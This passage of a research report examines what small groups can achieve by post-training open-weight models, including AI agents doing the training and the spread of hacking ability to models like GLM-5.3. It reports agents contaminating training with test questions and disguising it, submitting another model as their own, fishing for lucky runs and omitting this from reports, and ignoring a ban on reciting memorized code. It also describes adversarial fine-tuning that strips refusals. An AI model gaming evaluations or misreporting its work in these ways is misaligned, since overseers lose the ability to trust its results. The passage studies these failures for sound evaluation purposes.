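| 700 billion | 1,400 GB | 11,200 GB | 140 | $350–420 |

These figures are optimistic. They leave out memory for the text the model is working on, and long attempts at a task need a lot of it. Linking 140 chips to train one model also takes equipment and skills that a single machine does not require.

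Banerjee and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the downloaded weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. This takes little more memory than the weights alone. A model with 700 billion parameters then needs at least 18 chips, at $45 to $54 an hour, instead of 140. Compressing the fixed weights to half a byte each would reduce the minimum to five chips, with some loss of precision.

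Another approach is to store the whole model in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than memory on the chip. *Today's Overview* (2026), a digest of AI research, describes a system called MegaTrain that does this and sends the model through a single chip in pieces. It can train a model with 120 billion parameters at full precision. This removes the need to rent a cluster just to hold the model, but one chip would take a very long time to do the calculations for a large training run.

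The computing needed to train a model on a given text rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses for each token. A dense model uses all of them, so training one with 700 billion parameters takes about 100 times as much computing as training one with 7 billion. A run that costs $1,000 on the smaller model would cost about $100,000 on the larger one, so a group would need the largest of the three budgets instead of the smallest.

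Many of the largest open-weight models are cheaper to train than this suggests, because they use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so each token takes about five times as much calculation as in a dense model with 7 billion. But the chips still have to hold all 671 billion in memory. Moving from a small dense model to one like V3 therefore probably multiplies the cost by much more than five but less than 100, depending on how well the group keeps its chips busy.

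Some open-weight models now have more than 700 billion parameters. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, has about a trillion. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, describe it as the best open-weight model from the United States in some time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher and is much bigger. At two bytes per parameter, Ergo's weights alone would fill 25 H100s. A small group can afford to experiment freely on small models, but it may be able to afford only a few short runs on the strongest open-weight models.

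### Can an AI agent do the engineering?

These training bills exclude wages. Somebody has to find the data, write the training code, notice when a run is going wrong and decide what to try next. AI agents, models that can run programs and work through a task over many steps, already do some of this work.

Rank and colleagues built the PostTrainBench benchmark to measure how well agents can do the whole job. An agent gets a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours. It has to raise the model's score on one test, such as competition math, programming or health advice. It gets no starter code or training data. It may use any method, but it must not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The benchmark pairs four base models with seven tests, for 28 combinations.

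In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach programming to Google's Gemma-3-4B. It found a dataset online, wrote a training script and started training on about 203,000 examples, but the training timed out after nearly six hours. The agent cut the training set to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file, then trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The whole run took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude usage charges. Chip rent would add less than $30. The total would pay for about 20 minutes of a contractor's time at $100 an hour.

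The first published scores, from March 2026, were modest. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the versions that the developers had post-trained. The agent's lead over the untrained models partly reflects formatting, because many of those models' failures came from answering in the wrong format. The same models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily just by correcting such problems.

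Agents did much better when they had one narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of function calling, in which a model has to write a correct command for another program. Google's own version scored 67%. The comparison is slightly unfair because Google wanted a model that could do many things and the agent trained its version for only one, but a small group may also need a model for only one task.

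Scores have risen quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for one of the four base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised that model's average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, while Alibaba's own post-trained version scored 44.8%. The agent closed almost four-fifths of the gap, compared with a little over a third for the best agent in March, although the March average covered all four models. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.8% in November, and Kimi K3 reached 30.3% despite scoring zero on function calling. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so a group does not necessarily need a closed company's product to do this work.

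Most of these agents were not running self-improvement loops, though. Rank and colleagues went through the training scripts from the earlier tests and found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, generally with existing data. Only the Claude models tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks, and Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, used it on 3%. The benchmark is good evidence that agents can prepare data and fine-tune a small model, but weaker evidence that they can keep a long reinforcement learning run stable, which is probably harder.

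Agents have also post-trained a model inside a large company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did this from a fairly vague instruction. A small group could buy access to the same agent but would not have OpenAI's computing power or training software.

People still do much of this work with agents, and better agents save them time. In a small pilot run by the evaluator METR, participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those who worked with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Both groups had AI help, so the result shows the gain from a newer agent, not the gain over working alone. A faster script also saves chip rent every time a group uses it.

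### Checking the agent's work

Having AI agents do the engineering saves less if someone has to check all their work. In PostTrainBench, an AI judge raised 23 flags for contamination, meaning that an agent had let test questions into its training data. Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions copied from the test, apparently to make the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished model as its own work. Rank and colleagues gave cheating runs the score of the untrained model, but a group without such checks could easily think its model was much better than it was.

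*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a similar problem with a harder task. It tested whether an agent could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one, self-distillation policy optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen that method. Each received 3,000 hours of chip time, worth $7,500 to $9,000 at H100 prices, and had no internet access.

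Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The figure is 35% without adjusting for training speed, but Sol's method slowed training considerably. Sol seems to have adapted methods it already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents then repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol's report left them out.

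Prime Intellect, a company that works on open AI models, saw the same lack of invention when it had agents compete to speed up training. The better models chose and ran their experiments more carefully, but none came up with a fundamentally new method.

This matters less to a small group than to a leading company. A small group can improve a downloaded model with a published method, and ready-made code exists for the common ones. But Owen and Bye also tested newer models that appeared to have memorized the human method, and gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of them matched the paper's result. So following a recent method can be difficult too, and a group that tries still needs someone who can tell a real gain from a lucky run. That person no longer has to write much code, but must understand how to test a model.

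### What three budgets buy

In Banerjee and colleagues' study, synthetic labels provided most of their benefit for $400 or less. Spending $400 would use 40% of a hobbyist's $1,000 budget, 4% of a student group's $10,000 and 0.4% of a young company's $100,000. Enough human labels to be competitive would cost $13,000, which only the young company could afford. The table assumes that an H100 costs $2.50 to $3 an hour and that the group already has a base model and a cheap source of scores.

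| Budget | H100 time, if all of it goes on chips | What it could pay for | Largest remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 330–400 hours | $300 of synthetic comparisons and about 20 ten-hour runs on one chip, each with an agent doing the engineering, for a model of up to about 8 billion parameters | The hobbyist's own time |
| $10,000 | 3,300–4,000 hours | Two projects the size of DeepScaleR, or about 200 hours of LoRA training on the minimum 18 chips for a 700-billion-parameter model | Computing, including failed runs, if nobody draws a wage |
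| $100,000 | 33,000–40,000 hours | One run of the size OpenRSI allows for a 122-billion-parameter model, with about $40,000 left over, or roughly a quarter of the chip time behind R1 | Computing for large models, wages for small ones |

Wages can change what is affordable at any of these levels. At $100 an hour, one engineer's wages would use up $10,000 in two and a half weeks and $100,000 in about six months, leaving nothing for chips. Hobbyists and students often work unpaid, which makes their projects look cheaper than the same work at a company. Agents narrow that difference for routine fine-tuning of small models, where a day of engineering can now cost less than a day's chip rent. They reduce the total cost much less for large models and long tasks, where most of the money goes on computing regardless of who writes the code.

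## How much capability can a loop add, and where does it stop?

Self-improvement loops on small models have raised some test scores fivefold and slightly lowered others. The result depends heavily on how good the model was at the start and how much help it got from a stronger model.

### Measured gains

Many studies of open-ended answers use a test called AlpacaEval 2.0. An AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for length because judges tend to prefer longer answers.

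In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested a method called SynPO on this benchmark. In each round, the model writes new prompts and answers them, and a second copy, trained to improve drafts, rewrites the answers. SynPO then pairs each rewritten answer with a worse one from the original model. They also reran Yuan and colleagues' 2024 self-rewarding method, in which one model both writes answers and judges them.

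*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) started from a much stronger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The model compares its own answers in pairs, and each answer earns a reward based on how often it wins. The model earns a second reward when its verdicts form one consistent ranking.

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EVOL-RL, which adds a reward for varied reasoning to majority voting. The paper compared it with TTRL, the earlier majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues. Both methods trained on the problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, without the answers. The test was AIME 2025, which has 30 problems.

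| Method | Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, rerun by Dong and colleagues | Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 6.6% | 26.1% |
| Self-rewarding, rerun by Dong and colleagues | Llama3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 5.4% | 24.8% |
| SynPO | Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 6.6% | 34.0% |
| SynPO | Llama3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 5.4% | 32.1% |
| Self-rewarding, rerun by Ou and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 52.4% | 51.3% |
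| SERL | Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 52.4% | 59.9% |
| TTRL | Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2025 | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| EVOL-RL | Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2025 | 5.5% | 17.1% |

The SynPO gains depended heavily on GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the 18,000 example answers that seeded the process. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B on those answers brought it to 20.1%, and the best direct use of them reached 24.6%. The loop added about 7.5 points to that. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the test, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own. The gains also shrank in later rounds. Mistral gained 12.4 points in the second round and 2.3 in the fourth, and on a harder test, Arena-Hard, both models did slightly worse after the fourth round than after the third.

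Mistral's score on grade-school math problems fell from 34.7% to 31.1% during training, while Llama's rose from 51.9% to 55.7%. Dong and colleagues think Mistral's score fell because the model that filtered its preference pairs was far smaller than the one used for Llama and probably let more wrong answers through.

Self-rewarding added about 19 points to the two weak models and nothing to Qwen3-8B. It is hard to say whether this is because Qwen3-8B was already stronger or because the weak models had trained on examples from GPT-4 Turbo. Ou and colleagues left that stage out for Qwen3-8B to keep outside help from affecting the comparison. SERL's gain of 7.5 points, after a few dozen training steps, is probably a better guide to what a loop can do for a finished assistant without outside help.

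On AIME 2025, EVOL-RL raised the model's score by 11.6 points, from 5.5% to 17.1%, or from fewer than two of the 30 problems to about five. Comparing EVOL-RL with TTRL, which scored 4.6%, slightly overstates this gain because TTRL left the model worse than it started. With Qwen3-8B and a larger training set, TTRL's majority voting did much better, raising the score from 8.2% to 15.6%, while EVOL-RL reached 21.6%.

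### How majority voting collapses

Shafayat and colleagues studied majority voting over much longer training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialized for mathematics, and tested it on competition problems outside the training set. At its peak, the model solved about twice as many problems as before training. On two of the three training sets, it matched the peak of a model trained on the true answers. On DAPO, the largest and hardest set, it reached 75% of that model's final score.

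After 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, test accuracy began to fall and eventually collapsed. The reward for agreeing with the vote suddenly jumped. The researchers found that the outputs were essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

A model that gives every question the same answer gets the maximum reward from the vote. Every advantage is then zero, so training has no signal to push the model back toward real answers. This shortcut is easier to learn than difficult mathematics, which may be why the collapse came sooner on DAPO than on an easier dataset.

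The damage can be fairly narrow. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models trained with majority voting on mathematics scored about the same on programming and general knowledge before and after such a collapse. The paper suggests that the collapse mostly affects the final answer and leaves the reasoning before it intact. However, the random text in the other study shows that the reasoning does not always stay intact.

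Other rewards drawn from a model's own outputs fail too. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and test scores rose and then fell with all of them. A reward for giving high-probability answers made the answers very short, and rewards for low uncertainty made the model repeat itself. Tuning the settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

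He and colleagues also calculated how majority voting affects a single question. An idealized round of training multiplies the odds of the winning answer (its probability divided by the combined probability of all other answers) by e^(1/β), where β again limits how far the model can drift. In the earlier example, the wrong answer 308 beat 408 by five votes to three, so its odds start at 5 to 3. If each round doubles those odds, the probability of 308 rises from 62.5% to 77%, then 87%, then 93%.

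By then, 408 comes up only 7% of the time. At the start, eight attempts would have included it at least once in 98% of cases, but now they do so in only 44%. The loop is losing the answers that could have corrected it. This fits experiments in which He and colleagues trained the model on each of 25 problems separately. Its answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

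Zhou and colleagues found this loss of diversity in models that had not collapsed and whose average scores were still improving. When Qwen3-4B-Base trained by majority vote on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, its accuracy rose from 67.4% to 79.3%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.6% to 83.2%, a decline that a group checking only average accuracy would miss.

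### New ability, or old ability more often?

Rare correct answers can also disappear when a verifier grades accurately, and researchers disagree about what this implies about reinforcement learning. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, a single attempt fails 99% of the time, but at least one of 256 attempts succeeds about 92% of the time.

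*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with answer keys or program tests. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the untrained versions overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the untrained model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

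The researchers concluded that the training helps a model find solutions it could already produce. With distillation, by contrast, a student model could learn new ways of reasoning from its teacher and solve problems it couldn't solve before.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that falling pass@256 scores are weak evidence of whether a model has learned anything new. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 but can still make the model's answers less varied. In their long run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

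After the same training, the model solved some problems that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that it had previously solved. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above its starting level. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, but 256 failures don't prove that the starting model couldn't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

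*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation in which both sides are partly right. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so the chances multiply. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 30 steps in a row about 0.1% of the time. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes all 30 about 21% of the time. It can then solve problems that it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

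Studies of what changes inside the models have not settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clear by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed models' final outputs but not how they represent arithmetic errors. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be correct.

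Whether a skill is strictly new matters little to most users. Someone who runs a model once per task benefits greatly if its success rate rises from 1% to 60%. Someone with a good verifier could instead run the original model hundreds of times and keep an answer that passes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that training can make a model worse for this kind of search even as its average success rate improves, and recommends counting the problems that a model could solve before training but not after.

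### Why random rewards sometimes work

If training mostly brings out ability a model already has, a poor reward might be enough. In an extreme test, researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, reports that the model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from true rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

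One explanation is that the model had seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. True rewards steadily improved the model, random ones gave unstable results, and reversed ones quickly ruined it.

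Memorization may not fully explain the gains. Another proposed explanation is that limiting the size of each update strengthens, as a side effect, habits the model already favors, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Later work found that effect too small to explain the gains and saw improvements in some models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) reported different results from two saved versions of OLMo 2 trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. So luck in which answers earn a reward cannot fully explain the results, and the model being trained must matter too.

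This makes it easy for a small group to fool itself. A group that tries a new automatic scorer on a Qwen model and tests the result on MATH-500 could see a gain of 20 points even if the scorer is worthless. It could expose the problem by training a second copy on random rewards, which roughly doubles the cost of the experiment, or more cheaply by using a test written after the model's release.

### Repairs that add no outside information

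EVOL-RL aims to keep rare answers from disappearing. It gives answers that match the majority a reward between 0.5 and 1, and other valid answers a reward between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, answers with more unusual reasoning score higher. Majority answers always score higher than minority ones, so the model gets no reward for disagreeing just to be different.

The method has two other parts, one that keeps the model's word choices varied and one that allows larger updates toward rare, highly rewarded answers. Zhou and colleagues tested the method with each part removed in turn. In the run that reached 17.1% on AIME 2025, removing the novelty reward lowered the score by only 1.2 points, while removing the term for varied word choice lowered it to 6.6%. The novelty reward mattered more when they trained on MATH-500. All three parts preserve the model's chances of finding a right answer,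 but a vote still decides which answer is chosen.

Shafayat and colleagues found two simpler fixes. The first is to have the original model vote once on every problem before training starts and keep those answers fixed. Training was much more stable and worked about as well as with constantly updated votes. Some of the fixed answers are wrong, but the model can't raise its reward by giving the same answer to every problem. The second is to train on only the easiest third of DAPO, which delayed the collapse and brought the model close to matching one trained with true answers on the full set. The researchers could identify the easy problems without an answer key by how strongly the votes agreed.

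Training on very few problems also helps prevent collapse. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. A small set seems to change the model only locally. In one test, the model improved on other competition problems even though almost all the majority answers to its 32 training problems were wrong.

New tasks alone may not stop a model from converging on one answer for everything. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that a steady supply of new tasks contributes to this, because the model cannot settle on a separate answer for each. New tasks help more when they come with a check that does not depend on the model's own judgments, such as running a program. SynPO generates 50,000 new prompts per round and builds them around keywords from web text, which adds some variety from outside the model.

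### Repairs that bring in outside information

Early stopping needs only a little labeled data. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and used the true answers to see when accuracy peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test, so this small set was enough to choose the stopping point. Stopping there preserves the gains a group has already made but does not add to them.

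A judge from another model family adds much more information. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) rewarded answers whose wording a second model gave a high probability. The second model was a version of Google's Gemma, and the models in training had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In comparisons by two AI judges, the trained models beat their starting versions between 52.5% and 71.4% of the time.

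They also varied the judge for one small Qwen model. After training, the model beat its untrained version 70.0% of the time with the best Gemma judge and 63.0% with a copy of itself as judge. It still won 55.8% of the time with a judge that had random weights, so part of the gain did not come from the judge's knowledge. The Gemma judge may have done better because a different family is less likely to share the model's mistakes, but it was also larger and more capable than the Qwen judges.

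This method resembles distillation because it trains the model toward what another model would write. The model can't do well by giving every question the same answer, but it could drift toward the judge's style and pick up its errors. Gorbett and Shirazi saw neither problem, though they did not test long training runs, where majority voting failed.

### What a small group can expect

In subjects where answers can be checked reliably, a small group can expect large gains in how often a model gets a task right, as long as the model already succeeds occasionally. The size of the gain depends heavily on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several models on eight math problems with correct answers. A math-specialized Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before the training reward leveled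 off, while a Llama model with 3 billion gained 10.8. Some of Qwen's lead may come from having seen the test before, but it also gained more on a set of hard science questions, 10.5 points to 3.9. A model can't learn much mathematics from eight problems, so most of the improvement must come from earlier training.

A group can make a weak starting model more suitable for the loop by training it further first. The Llama model learned little from majority votes until Rahman and colleagues trained its base version on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and 43,500 worked solutions. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 700 H100-hours, or roughly $2,000, by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token and with the chips at 40% of peak speed. The student group with $10,000 could afford that, but a 70-billion-parameter model would cost over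 20 times as much.

An answer key isn't always necessary if the task itself defines success. A study by He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic, which a small Qwen model could do itself. The model's accuracy rose from above 60% to over 80% without the collapse seen in the other loops. Many programming tasks are also easier to check than to solve. A group that has only majority votes should expect an early gain and plan to stop before the decline.

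In open-ended subjects, the likely gains are smaller and harder to trust. A loop can make a finished assistant's answers somewhat more appealing to an AI judge, by 7.5 points in SERL's case, but none of these studies shows that it can give a model expert knowledge it lacked. Larger gains usually come from weak starting models, and a small group rarely has a reason to start from one. After training with the Gemma judge, the base version of Llama-3.2-1B won only 6.5% of comparisons with Meta's own assistant built from the same base model, which anyone could download for free.

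## Does this reach dangerous skills such as hacking and biology?

Self-improvement loops work best where a computer can check the answers. This is possible for much of hacking but not for most of biology, where testing a procedure takes a laboratory and judging a written plan takes an expert. Training without human labelers should therefore improve a model's hacking more than its biology. The evidence now suggests that it does, although an early large test seemed to show the opposite.

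### What a computer can check

Security specialists practice on capture-the-flag challenges. The organizer hides a short string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately flawed program or website, and a contestant normally has to break in to read it. A script marks each attempt by comparing the contestant's answer with the flag. Scripts can also mark other security tasks by checking whether a flawed program crashes or whether an intruder gains control of a test machine. A group can run thousands of attempts on its own computers without anyone reading them.

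Suppose instead that a group wanted to train a model to plan laboratory work. With 1,000 tasks and eight attempts at each, one round would produce 8,000 plans. A technician who could test 20 plans a week would need nearly eight years to score them. The scores would also be unreliable, since a sound plan can fail because of a contaminated sample or an unsteady hand. An expert could score the plans by reading them, but the group would then be relying on a human labeler again and paying a specialist's wages. A model could score them instead, but nothing in the training loop would show when it had approved a plan that fails in practice.

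Some biology tasks, such as exam questions, have answer keys, so a loop can train a model on them. The model could learn to answer more questions correctly, but it might be no better at guiding somebody through an experiment.

### OpenAI's attempt to build the worst case

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, with about 120 billion parameters, as dangerous as they could. They trained it once for biology and once for hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an adversary who could not build such a model from scratch but could do a great deal of further training, with technical expertise, good training software and the ability to collect specialist data. The adversary's computing budget was around seven figures in dollars, at least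 ten times the largest of the three budgets considered here.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to answer questions using a web browser, to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and not to refuse. They compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model. It did well on written questions but was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures, even though the researchers had trained it to do this.

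For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on harder ones meant for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. They also tested the models, including o3, on five simulated computer networks, and no model completed any of them without hints. Three other methods of drawing out more ability each added at most four points.

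Hacking performance hardly changed despite the good verifier, while biology performance improved substantially. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On one test, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. The gain therefore reflects what the model would share and look up more than any biology it learned.

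Removing refusals and adding browsing could not help much with hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking tests and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses: it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on long tasks of this kind, so training on a few hundred security exercises did little to fix those weaknesses. A verifier can score attempts, but training still requires a wide range of tasks and a model that can sometimes complete them.

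This is fairly reassuring about what a small actor could have done with gpt-oss at the time. OpenAI had its most effective training methods, its own specialists and far more money than a small actor would, yet it improved the model's hacking ability only a little. In biology, Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice would have, so a lack of human labelers was not the only obstacle.

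But the study does not set a firm upper limit. The training sets were small, the security exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools were basic. The researchers also did not modify the rival open-weight models, so the study understates what someone could have done with them. The result applies to one model from 2025, and a small actor can now start from a much stronger one.

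### GLM-5.3 a year later

The Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and published its weights after a short delay for safety testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company built it solely by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing the design. During this training, the model attempted tasks in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. Z.ai's developers could not build enough of these themselves, so the company had AI agents build them and, for some tasks, the graders as well. Z.ai counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

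Z.ai also had the model practice security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The process looks much like a self-improvement loop run by a company, with software doing work that once needed programmers as well as labelers. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much human work remained.

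GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets in writing a program that exploits it. In Z.ai's own tests, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The company had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws and had not set out to double its ability to exploit them. 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled.

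Open-weight models have also improved at longer attacks, though from a lower starting point. The security company Irregular tests models on simulated attacks in which each stage depends on the one before. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages but never finished an attack. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once each (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). That was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model.

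GLM-5.3 improved at hacking where gpt-oss had not, probably because it started out stronger and practiced on many more kinds of task. Some were long, ordinary software engineering tasks, such as finding out why a program had slowed down and proving that the fix worked. These tasks give a model practice in persisting and using tools carefully, which gpt-oss did not do. If this explanation is right, part of the gain in hacking came from training unrelated to security, and a group that wanted only a better programming assistant could also end up with a model that is better at hacking.

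A small group could not repeat this training. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights alone would fill 19 H100 chips, and Z.ai is a listed company that took in $105 million in revenue in 2025. But the group doesn't need to repeat the training, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 also gets its hacking skill.

### Two ways to score an exploit

On September 17, 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an assessment calling GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), quotes that assessment. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 exploit attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability,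 succeeded in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance.

Those counts look much lower than CAISI's scores. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's 56 successes in 410 attempts is about 14%. The gap probably comes mainly from CAISI's partial credit. CAISI awards up to 16 marks for each of 41 flaws, for steps ranging from crashing the program to fully controlling what code it runs. A model that earned half the marks on every flaw would score 50% without producing one complete exploit. Anthropic's 410 attempts would be consistent with ten tries at each of the same 41 flaws, with credit only for success.

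| Model | Share of marks on ExploitBench | Successes in Anthropic's 410 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% (CAISI), 24.4% (Z.ai) | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% (Z.ai) | 50 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% (CAISI) | 56 |

The two measures can give very different results. Kimi K3 earned 32.2% of the marks in Z.ai's tests, but when CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in July, it did not gain full control on any of the 41 flaws. The share of marks is useful for tracking progress because it rises before a model can complete an exploit. The number of complete exploits matters more for judging the risk of actual attacks.

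GLM-5.3 is slightly behind Mythos Preview by either measure, and Mythos Preview is about four months older. Z.ai's figure may be a little high, since its score for GLM-5.2 was three points above CAISI's. The lag is still consistent with an earlier estimate from UK AISI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which covered GLM-5.2 but not GLM-5.3, put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

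### From exercises to real software

A verifier can also accept answers that don't demonstrate the intended skill. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. The model had seen much of that code in training, and Pogorelec reports that code it reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Using memory broke no rules in these tests, but it would help much less with private code that the model had never seen. In separate tests, Irregular forbade the model to write out code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. A loop that checks only the answer would reward that behavior.

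Tests on current software avoid some of this problem. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox releases for which Mozilla, the browser's developer, had published security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model built a working attack on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read a file from their computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Mozilla has since fixed another flaw that the most recent attacks relied on.

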